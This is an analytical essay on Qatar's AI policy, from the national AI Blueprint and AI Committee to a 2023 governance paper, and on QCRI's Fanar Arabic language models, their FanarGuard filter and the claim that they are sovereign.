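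In a footnote, QCAI argued that many ethical questions about AI "have to be studied in the context of local cultural norms". Its evidence was a 2018 paper in Nature on the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people around the world chose whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. The preference for sparing the young over the old was weaker in a group of countries that included Saudi Arabia and Pakistan. This suggests that a liver transplant rule borrowed from Europe might give age more weight than people in the Gulf would, although the experiment didn't measure Qatari views on transplants.

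The Blueprint has no rule for deciding between local norms and international guidelines when they conflict. Chauhan and colleagues came closer to one by proposing that Qatar first write principles consistent with its own norms, then turn them into rules by adapting "relevant clauses" from European and Singaporean documents. Local norms would usually prevail under this approach, because Qatar would pick the foreign clauses that suited it. The approach is workable, but it makes the promise of consistency with international guidelines much weaker than it sounds.

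### The AI Committee

QCAI named no regulator to enforce the framework. The closest to one is the government's AI Committee, which started work three years after the Blueprint's adoption. The cabinet approved a first draft of the decision to create it on 3 March 2021, according to the business news site Verdict, and approved a draft again in the middle of that year, Gulf Times reported. The minister appointed its members in 2022. The ministry announced the first meeting on 20 November 2022, in *The Artificial Intelligence Committee Holds Its First Meeting*.

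The committee's main job is to implement the national strategy and coordinate ministries' AI projects. According to the ministry's *Artificial Intelligence Committee*, it also makes recommendations on training, proposes support for startups and research, deals with foreign institutions, and reports periodically on the strategy's progress. None of the listed tasks lets it investigate companies, hear complaints or impose fines, so someone harmed by an AI system would have little reason to go to it. It also sits inside a ministry whose job is to promote AI, and its members include the Interior Ministry, a likely user of AI for security.

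At the first meeting the members agreed to write an implementation plan. *The Strategic Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper by Erbad and Wright for an HBKU research institute, described the committee as still developing the plan when ChatGPT was already in wide use. It also called for wide collaboration on "the finalization of the national AI strategy", although the government had adopted the strategy in 2019. The ministry's page on the committee lists the 2019 strategy and a set of AI guidelines, but no implementation plan or progress report.

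Elmagarmid's place on the committee is uncertain. Gulf Times reported that the cabinet's first draft made a representative of QCRI vice-president and gave HBKU a separate seat. A Qatar University biography, WISE and the biographical note in the 2023 governance paper all call Elmagarmid co-chair of the "AI National Committee". But the ministry's *The Artificial Intelligence Committee* lists only one chairman, Hassan Jassim Al Sayed, an adviser to the minister. The list of members includes HBKU and Qatar University, but not QCRI or a vice-chair.

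Most likely, Elmagarmid holds HBKU's seat and serves as vice-chair, and his biographies call that role "co-chair". QCRI is part of HBKU, so one seat could cover both, and the Qatar University biography also lists him as HBKU's acting vice president for research. The three biographies share much of their wording and probably come from the same text, so they are not three independent sources. The ministry's list names organisations but not their representatives, so it neither rules him out nor confirms his title.

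In April 2026 the Amir made Elmagarmid deputy chairman of the new board of the Qatar Innovation and Scientific Research Foundation, according to The Peninsula's *Amir establishes Board of Directors of Qatar Innovation and Scientific Research Foundation* (2026).

### The 2023 governance paper

*A Governance Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Qatar* is the fullest statement on regulation that Elmagarmid has signed. Its title page lists him last, after Lokendra Chauhan, Sanjay Chawla and Nizi Nazar. Chauhan had worked at QCRI before founding a company that builds AI for satellite images, and Nazar was a research associate at QCRI. HBKU's Global Institute for Strategic Research published the paper. It is advice to the government, as the Blueprint was before its adoption.

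The authors compared three ways of regulating AI. The European Union writes detailed law to protect individual rights. The United States mostly lets companies innovate and steps in when abuses appear. Singapore publishes voluntary guidelines and learns from them before deciding what to make compulsory. They also described China's approach, in which the state sets the goals and can change the rules quickly, but left it out of the comparison.

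They preferred a mixture in which Qatar would start with voluntary guidelines, as Singapore did, because the two countries have similar sizes, aims and systems of government. Qatar would take its classification of risks from the EU's AI Act, then a draft. The act bans systems that threaten fundamental rights. It requires risk management, human oversight, testing and an entry in a public register for high-risk systems, such as those used in policing or to run a power grid. For most other systems, it requires only that users be told they are dealing with AI.

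The mixture has a serious weakness. The high-risk label matters in Europe because it brings compulsory duties, but the authors wanted compliance in Qatar to be voluntary at first. Patients need protection from careless hospitals, yet those hospitals could then choose not to test their transplant systems or publish the results. Voluntary rules are also hard to reconcile with the authors' promise of legal certainty for investors. They praised soft law because the government can drop or change requirements later, but a company planning a five-year investment wants to avoid such changes.

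Still, they had a good reason to go slowly. Many of the paper's web references date from July 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, and the authors had to add generative AI to an argument built largely around older systems. A detailed law drafted in Doha in 2021 would have needed the same revision. That is a reason to wait a year or two, but it gets weaker the longer the voluntary period lasts.

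For bolder ideas, the authors proposed a "regulatory sandbox", a place to try out a rule before applying it to the whole country. Qatar has free zones with their own jurisdiction, so it could test a rule there first. They had three experiments in mind:

- **A property right in trained models.** The same code trained on data from Qatar and on data from India gives two different models, each with its own value, and the authors thought that neither copyright nor patents fitted them well.
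- **AI audits.** Companies would try out different ways of checking a system for unfairness and other harms, so that Qatar could learn which ones work.
- **A "reference AI-stack".** This is a complete working system, from computers through general-purpose models to applications, on which engineers could test safety measures, the security of models, and watermarks that identify AI-generated content.

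The audits look the most useful, because many governments want them and few knew how to run them in 2023. The property right is harder to justify, because a right that exists only in a Qatari free zone can't stop anyone from copying a model in California, and companies can already keep their models secret.

The authors also wanted clear checklists and government help for companies trying to comply, and agreements that would let data move between emerging economies under shared safeguards. They called for international accords as well, because a country may be unable to punish a small foreign firm that breaks its AI law. They also proposed making Qatar a "living lab" for AI companies, with diverse data and fast approval of experiments on human subjects. One of their two stated aims for regulation was to stop companies from overreaching into the rights of "Qatar's citizenry", but this overlooks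 the roughly nine in ten residents who are not citizens and who account for most of the data's diversity. A migrant worker whose right to stay depends on an employer cannot easily refuse to take part in an experiment. Fast approval requires stronger protection for people in that position, but the authors did not propose any.

Their most cautious proposal was an "AI-free moat" around critical infrastructure. No AI system would control the electricity or water grid directly, and a human expert would have to approve every action. They argued that engineers can base guarantees about older systems on the laws of physics, while AI systems learn from data and come with no proof that they will behave safely.

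Whether the moat works depends on how carefully the expert checks. If an AI system makes a recommendation every two minutes during a twelve-hour shift, and one in 180 is dangerous, the operator sees 360 recommendations, two of them dangerous. Someone who has just approved 150 good ones in a row is likely to approve the next without much thought. The moat would need a slower flow of decisions, or occasional planted errors to keep the operator alert, and the authors discussed neither. Qatar's International Media Office reports that the national electricity and water company launched an "AI-enabled smart grid" with Microsoft in 2023. It is unclear from the government's short description whether the system only advises staff, which would preserve the moat, or switches power by itself, which would not.

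The paper is far more specific than pillar six about what regulation should look like, and it covers a wider range of risks. In 2019 QCAI worried mainly about bias, opacity and privacy. The 2023 paper also discusses false statements by chatbots, AI-assisted cyberattacks and interference in elections. It warns that AI "might escape human comprehension and control" unless its builders design it to be safe and aligned with human aims.

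That sentence is in the summary, and the rest of the paper doesn't develop it or estimate how likely such a loss of control is. Elmagarmid signed the paper with three other people. No statement of his own on loss of control or catastrophic misuse has turned up, so his view of those risks is unknown. He may have said more in talks and interviews.

### Rules and guidelines up to late 2026

By late 2026 Qatar had no general law on AI. The 2016 privacy law, which is older than the Blueprint, applies to AI systems that process personal data. Finance has the closest to binding AI rules. A guideline issued by the Qatar Central Bank in September 2024 requires the firms it licenses to get its approval before they launch a high-risk system. The National Cyber Security Agency also published guidelines on the secure use of AI in 2024, and the communications ministry has its own AI guidelines. This approach,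 with voluntary guidance for most of the economy, is close to what Chauhan and colleagues recommended, although no public document credits their paper.

Qatar may soon have an AI law. The Shura Council (2026), Qatar's legislative assembly, debated AI governance on 27 April 2026. Members worried that technology was moving faster than legislation, and asked who would be liable for harm done by AI systems. They also raised bias, privacy and dependence on foreign technology. Middle East AI News' *Qatar's Shura Council mulls next steps for future AI legislation* describes the result as a motion to draft an AI law. The council says it sent the motion to its committee on health, general services and the environment for study, so there was not yet a bill to vote on. In October 2026 the cabinet approved draft legislation on children's rights and digital protection, according to The Peninsula's *Qatar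 Cabinet approves draft legislation on children's right and digital protection* (2026).

The new National Centre for AI could enforce such a law. In September 2025, the cabinet approved a draft resolution to establish the centre (The Peninsula, *Qatar Cabinet approves draft resolution establishing National Center for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The Amir ratified its creation about a year later. If the government makes the centre the regulator, it will need to keep the centre independent of the officials who promote AI, which it has not done with the AI Committee.

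Qatar's 2019 AI strategy remains in force. The International Media Office still presented its six pillars as national policy in 2026, and the research fund that the ministry launched that February supplemented the strategy. The strategy predates ChatGPT and has no section on the general-purpose models that the government now buys and builds.

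## Fanar and the case for an Arabic language model, 2024 to 2026

Fanar is Qatar's own general-purpose AI, a family of systems centred on Arabic. Its core is a large language model, which is trained on very large amounts of text to interpret and produce language. QCRI began the project in early 2024 with the communications ministry as sponsor. The prime minister unveiled it at the World Summit AI in Doha that December, according to the Government Communications Office's *His Excellency the Prime Minister Unveils Fanar*. More than three years before ChatGPT came out, the Blueprint had listed Arabic among the fields in which Qatar should build its own AI.

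### Elmagarmid's argument

Elmagarmid has made the case for Fanar mostly in short remarks to the press. When Qatar's Ministry of Communications and Information Technology presented the plan in May 2024, he spoke of "the protection and growth of our mother tongue in the age of AI", according to the ministry's *HE the Minister* (2024). At the launch he said that the internet had left Middle Eastern users "out a little bit" and that Fanar would fill this niche. "We are not trying to create a ChatGPT type", he added, as quoted in John's *Fanar aims to bolster global prominence of Arabic language in AI technologies* (2024). A month later he told a media conference that QCRI was not competing with ChatGPT or Gemini, according to Abbassi's *Qatar's first Arabic-centric LLM AI takes spotlight in 'AI in Media' Conference* (2025). The goal was to make up for "the lack of attention to Arabic language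 in AI development".

Elmagarmid argues that general models serve Arabic speakers poorly because Arabic is scarce online, and that Qatar should fill this gap and stay out of the rest of the market.

More than 400 million people speak Arabic, but it makes up about 0.5% of text on the web, against 46% for English. Everyone who builds an Arabic model faces this shortage, so QCRI gains an edge only if it has texts that Google lacks or makes better use of the texts that both have. Fanar's partners include the national library, Al Jazeera and the ministry of Islamic affairs, according to Hamad Bin Khalifa University's *Fanar*, and they may well hold Arabic texts that are not on the open web. QCRI also filled some of the gap by translating English text by machine, but a model that learns Arabic vocabulary from a translated American web page won't learn much about Arab life from it.

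It is harder to say whether general models still serve Arabic speakers poorly. In *FanarGuard*, Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar (2025) had three people rate answers to questions about Arab social norms. They failed 30–37% of answers from general models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, and about 20% of answers from Fanar and a Saudi model, ALLaM. Most of the questions came from users who had complained about Fanar's answers, so the test was, if anything, hard on Fanar. But GPT-4o was more than two years old by late 2026, so the results may not apply to newer general models.

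Dialects are probably still a weak point. In August 2026 The National (2026) reported on an Abu Dhabi university's test of 13 national dialects. Earlier studies had found that many models understand everyday Arabic much better than they produce it. Fanar doesn't necessarily do better than the leading general models. When QCRI compared speech recognition systems on long recordings, its own system made the fewest errors in formal Arabic, but Google's Gemini made the fewest in dialect.

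QCRI has published no comparison of Fanar 2.0's written answers with those of the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so there is little reason to believe that Fanar knows more or reasons better in standard Arabic than they do. Elmagarmid seems to accept this. In December 2025 he said that many global models may be more powerful, according to Qatar News Agency's *QRCI Executive Director to QNA* (2025), and stressed privacy instead.

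Fanar also cannot entirely avoid competing, because an Egyptian student who wants a chemistry problem explained in Arabic will use whichever app explains it best. The niche makes more sense for tasks that American companies have little reason to do well. Fanar 2.0 has a component for religious questions that can calculate inheritance shares and *zakat*, the alms that Muslims owe on their wealth, and another that writes classical Arabic poetry in a chosen metre.

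### How QCRI built the first Fanar

The first version of Fanar ran two language models side by side. *Fanar*, by Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues, describes how QCRI built them. Elmagarmid is one of the paper's several dozen authors, who are listed alphabetically.

Fanar Star has 7 billion parameters, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. QCRI trained it from scratch on nearly a trillion tokens, the units into which software splits text. About 40% were Arabic, 50% English and 10% computer code. The team trained the model on this collection twice, then on a filtered version with more Arabic, and finally on 100 billion tokens of its best text.

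Fanar Prime has 9 billion parameters and is based on Gemma-2, a Google model with publicly released weights. Google had trained Gemma-2 on 8 trillion tokens, and QCRI trained it further on another trillion tokens of its own. A program sorted users' questions by subject. It sent science and reasoning questions to Prime, so from the start Fanar relied on Google's model for the subjects that need the most reasoning. Religious questions went to a system that looks up Islamic texts before it answers, and the rest went to Star.

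Elmagarmid was proud of the tokenizer, the part that cuts text into tokens. "We developed our own tokenizer specifically designed for Arabic language", he told the media conference. Engineers usually build a tokenizer by counting which letters most often occur together, and if most of the text they count is English, few of the resulting tokens are useful for Arabic. The word *wabikitAbihim* ("and with their book") is written with eight letters, w-b-k-t-A-b-h-m, because Arabic writing normally leaves out short vowels. At worst, such a tokenizer cuts the word into eight single letters. A tokenizer that splits words as Farasa does can cut it into four meaningful parts: w ("and"), b ("with"), ktAb ("book") and hm ("their").

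The same token, ktAb, then appears in "my book", "the book" and "and with their book", so what the model learns from one helps with the others. The four-part version also lets the model fit in more text. The first Fanar could handle about 8,000 tokens at a time, enough for 1,000 words like this one at eight tokens each, or 2,000 at four.

But a model's parameters are tied to the tokens it was first trained on. For Prime, QCRI kept Gemma's vocabulary but trimmed it from about 250,000 tokens to 128,256. QCRI therefore seems to have used the Arabic tokenizer only for Star. It has since replaced both models with a single one that also starts from Gemma, so the tokenizer that Elmagarmid singled out in January 2025 is probably no longer in Fanar's main model.

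### Fanar 2.0

QCRI released Fanar 2.0 on 9 December 2025. Its main model, Fanar-27B, has 27 billion parameters, and QCRI built it by training Google's Gemma-3-27B further. Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) explain in *Fanar 2.0* that training a competitive model of this size from scratch would have taken far more computing power than they had. They worked with 256 Nvidia H100 chips, and the further training on raw text took about 75,000 chip-hours, or about twelve days if all 256 ran at once.

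The team tried three mixtures of text:

- 50 billion tokens of hand-picked Arabic, English and code.
- 70 billion tokens that combined some of this with educational web pages.
- 30 billion tokens weighted towards English texts paired with their Arabic translations.

After each run they trained on another 8 billion tokens while reducing the size of the adjustments to zero, so that the parameters could settle. They then averaged three of the resulting versions, parameter by parameter, giving the version from the first mixture 60% of the weight and the other two 20% each. If a parameter had the values 0.50, 0.40 and 0.30 in the three versions, the average would be 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.44.

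The averaged model scored 66.6% on a set of Arabic tests, better than any single run, and its English score stayed at about 80%. Google's original model had already scored 63.3% in Arabic, so on this measure most of Fanar-27B's ability came from Google's model. Abbas and colleagues stress that they used about an eighth as many tokens as for the first Fanar. The comparison is flattering because Google had already trained Gemma-3 on trillions of tokens. The team's table also lists a total of about 166 billion tokens, not the 120 billion in the summary.

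Next the team trained the model on about four million examples of good answers, and then on 280,000 pairs of answers to teach it to prefer the better one in each pair. Some of the worse answers were ones Fanar's users had disliked. To reduce invented facts, the team also taught the model to check its answers. For instance, if asked when the poet al-Mutanabbi died, it might answer 965 and then answer the reverse question, which famous poet died in 965. If the two answers are inconsistent, it should say that it doesn't know.

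Google's own chat version of Gemma-3-27B is the best comparison because it started from the same weights. The table also includes two other Arabic-centred models: Karnak, which builds on a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Jais-2 from Abu Dhabi.

| Test | Fanar-27B | Gemma-3-27B | Karnak (40B) | Jais-2 (70B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge in Arabic (MMMLU) | 67.4 | 67.7 | 77.8 | 69.0 |
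| Arabic school and exam knowledge (ArabicMMLU) | 74.7 | 72.2 | 81.2 | 79.0 |
| Arabic grammar (Nahw) | 46.9 | 43.8 | 46.1 | 53.1 |
| Reading in dialect (Belebele) | 86.8 | 85.5 | 85.3 | 86.7 |
| Arab culture (PalmX) | 72.7 | 70.7 | 75.1 | 75.7 |
| QCRI's test of cultural fit | 4.32 | 3.34 | 3.26 | 3.30 |
| QCRI's test of Arabic conversation | 9.25 | 9.77 | 9.16 | 8.84 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 23.3 | 40.0 | 20.0 | 16.7 |

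Fanar-27B is a little better than Gemma on most of the tests of Arabic language and culture. It is worse at mathematics, solving seven of 30 competition problems to Gemma's 12, and it scores lower than Gemma on QCRI's own test of Arabic conversation. Its one large lead is in cultural fit, where QCRI chose the norms, trained the model on them and wrote the test. On another in-house test, of Arabic linguistics, a table by Abbas and colleagues shows Fanar well behind Meta's Llama on word structure, 67.7 to 77.2, although they report that Fanar came first in every category.

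### FanarGuard, and who decides what fits

Every question to Fanar 2.0 and every answer from it passes through a filter called FanarGuard, which scores answers from 1 to 5 separately for harmlessness and cultural fit. Fanar-27B needs such a filter because, although it came second of nine models in an overall safety evaluation, it came last in the category called "safety and alignment".

Tests of FanarGuard, a filter for harmful content, provide good evidence for working in Arabic. Fatehkia and colleagues measured filters by F1 score, which is highest when a filter catches every harmful answer and flags no harmless ones. WildGuard, a leading filter built for English, scored 0.86 in English but only 0.57 on the same tests in Arabic, while FanarGuard scored about 0.82 in both languages. A specifically Arabic filter may not be necessary, though, since PolyGuard, which covers 17 languages, scored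 0.83 in Arabic.

The cultural score is more controversial. QCRI labels some answers safe but culturally unfitting, including a recipe for Caribbean black cake, which contains rum, and advice that it is fine to keep a distance from parents who disapprove of how you live. Several groups helped decide that these answers don't fit.

Fanar's users flagged answers they thought clashed with Arab norms. Fatehkia and colleagues sorted these complaints into topics, such as family, gender roles, religion and politics, and added more topics. They then had language models write questions and answers on those topics, and a panel of four models rate the answers. Two of the raters came from Alibaba, one from Google and one from the Canadian company Cohere. The Google model and one of the Alibaba models had also written some of the answers, so they may have rated their own work. For cultural fit, the team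 kept the lowest of the four ratings. If three models rated an answer 5 and the fourth rated it 2, the answer got a 2.

People rated the answers only in the final test, when three bilingual annotators hired through a local company scored 1,448 of them. FanarGuard's scores differed from the annotators' average by 0.79 points, while each annotator differed from the average of the other two by 0.80. Fatehkia and colleagues conclude that the filter agrees with people better than people agree with each other. But on another measure of agreement in the same table, the annotators scored 0.64 and the filter 0.54. The comparison also favored the filter because an average of three people's scores varies less than an average of two.

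Three annotators can't represent the whole Arab world, and the team says it did not try to model differences between Arab communities, only points of sharp contrast with the West. *LLM Alignment for the Arabs* (2025) rightly asks in its subtitle whether Arabs have one homogeneous culture or diverse ones. A Christian family in Beirut, for example, may see nothing wrong with a rum cake. FanarGuard can allow for such differences to some extent, because whoever installs it chooses the score below which it blocks an answer. A Lebanese newspaper could set the threshold at 2 and a school in Doha could set it at 4.

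This also means that the institution running the filter has the final say, not its users. That hardly matters for cakes, but the filter also covers political and geopolitical sensitivity, and a government that sets a high threshold there could block criticism of itself in the name of culture. QCRI could reduce the risk by publishing the threshold it uses in its own app and telling users when the cultural score has blocked an answer.

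### What "sovereign" means

Sovereign AI is AI that a state or its institutions build, run and control themselves, though people disagree about how much of it has to be local. Abbas and colleagues, Elmagarmid among them, write that QCRI designed, built and runs every component of Fanar 2.0 "with no dependency on external AI providers". The same paper lists the models from which the components started:

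- The main language model continues from Google's Gemma-3-27B, and the religious component runs on top of it.
- FanarGuard continues from Google's Gemma-3-4B.
- The image and video reader continues from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B.
- The translation system goes back to Meta's Llama-3-8B.

The team also used Gemini to write training examples for the image reader. A model learns its behaviour from its training examples, so the team can't be right when it says that closed models like Gemini have no influence on how Fanar behaves in use.

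The claim is true in a narrower sense. QCRI has its own copies of all these weights, so Fanar would still work if Google cut Qatar off. Elmagarmid explained sovereignty in similar terms in December 2025, when he told Qatar News Agency that an organisation can run Fanar in a closed system so that sensitive data never leaves it. For a hospital or a ministry, that is an advantage over sending patient files or draft laws to a company in California.

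This privacy is not an advantage over Gemma, though, because a hospital in Doha could download Google's weights and run them in the same closed system. Elmagarmid's privacy argument supports using any model with public weights, so the hospital would need to value Fanar's Arabic or its cultural training to prefer it. People who use the public chat app also don't get this privacy, since QCRI uses the app's logs to train new versions.

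Qatar depends more on foreign companies for the next Fanar than for the current one. If Google and Alibaba stopped releasing model weights, QCRI would have to build on ageing models or go back to training small ones from scratch. It would also need more chips, which Nvidia can sell to Qatar only if the US government allows it. According to the first Fanar paper, access to high-end chips is often constrained.

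Google Cloud's role in the first version is less clear. If QCRI only rented Google's computers to train the model, it no longer depended on them once it had the weights. If it also ran the public service on them, Google could have interrupted that service. The ministry that sponsors Fanar has not tried to avoid foreign suppliers. Around the launch of Fanar 2.0, it signed partnerships with Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle and Scale AI, according to The Peninsula.

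Qatar Foundation calls Fanar the first "fully homegrown" Arabic large language model. The Star model fits that description fairly well, but Fanar 2.0 does not include it.

### Other Arab models

Other Gulf states give similar reasons for building Arabic models, with different emphases. The National presents the Emirati models, Jais and Falcon Arabic, as a way to make the internet more representative for Arabic speakers everywhere. The latest, Jais 3, can transcribe dialects from 19 Arab countries, according to Arafa's *Talking your language* (2026). In Saudi Arabia, a column in Okaz praised a new model, humain-m3, for treating Arabic as more than an add-on to an English system. The state-owned company HUMAIN announced the model in September 2026, but a Chinese company, MiniMax, built it, according to TradeArabia's *HUMAIN unveils frontier Arabic language model developed by MiniMax* (2026).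 Nature Asia describes the Emirati, Saudi and Qatari projects as efforts to protect cultural identity and become more self-reliant in technology.

These projects are a bigger threat to Fanar's niche than ChatGPT, because they have the same purpose and some have more data. According to Okaz, humain-m3 was trained on over a trillion Arabic tokens, while QCRI's whole collection has about 410 billion. If good Arabic text is as scarce as these developers all say, they would do better to share it, much as the Blueprint once proposed that small countries do.

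### December 2026

At the launch of Fanar 2.0, Elmagarmid said that QCRI had already started on Fanar 3.0, "which will be released in December 2026" (John, 2025, *Fanar 2.0 a major leap in Arabic AI technology*). There was no sign of it by 5 December 2026, but it is too early to call it late, since QCRI released the first two versions on 10 December 2024 and 9 December 2025.

In the same interview, Elmagarmid welcomed Qai, the sovereign wealth fund's new AI company, as evidence that Qatar was becoming a hub for AI companies. QCRI had built Fanar on Google's weights because it couldn't afford the computing to train a model from scratch. With the fund's backing, Qai could pay for that computing if it chose to.

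Someone other than Elmagarmid may decide what Fanar does next, because HBKU is looking for a new executive director of QCRI to start in March 2027. The notice gives no reason for the opening, but Elmagarmid is in his early seventies and may be retiring.
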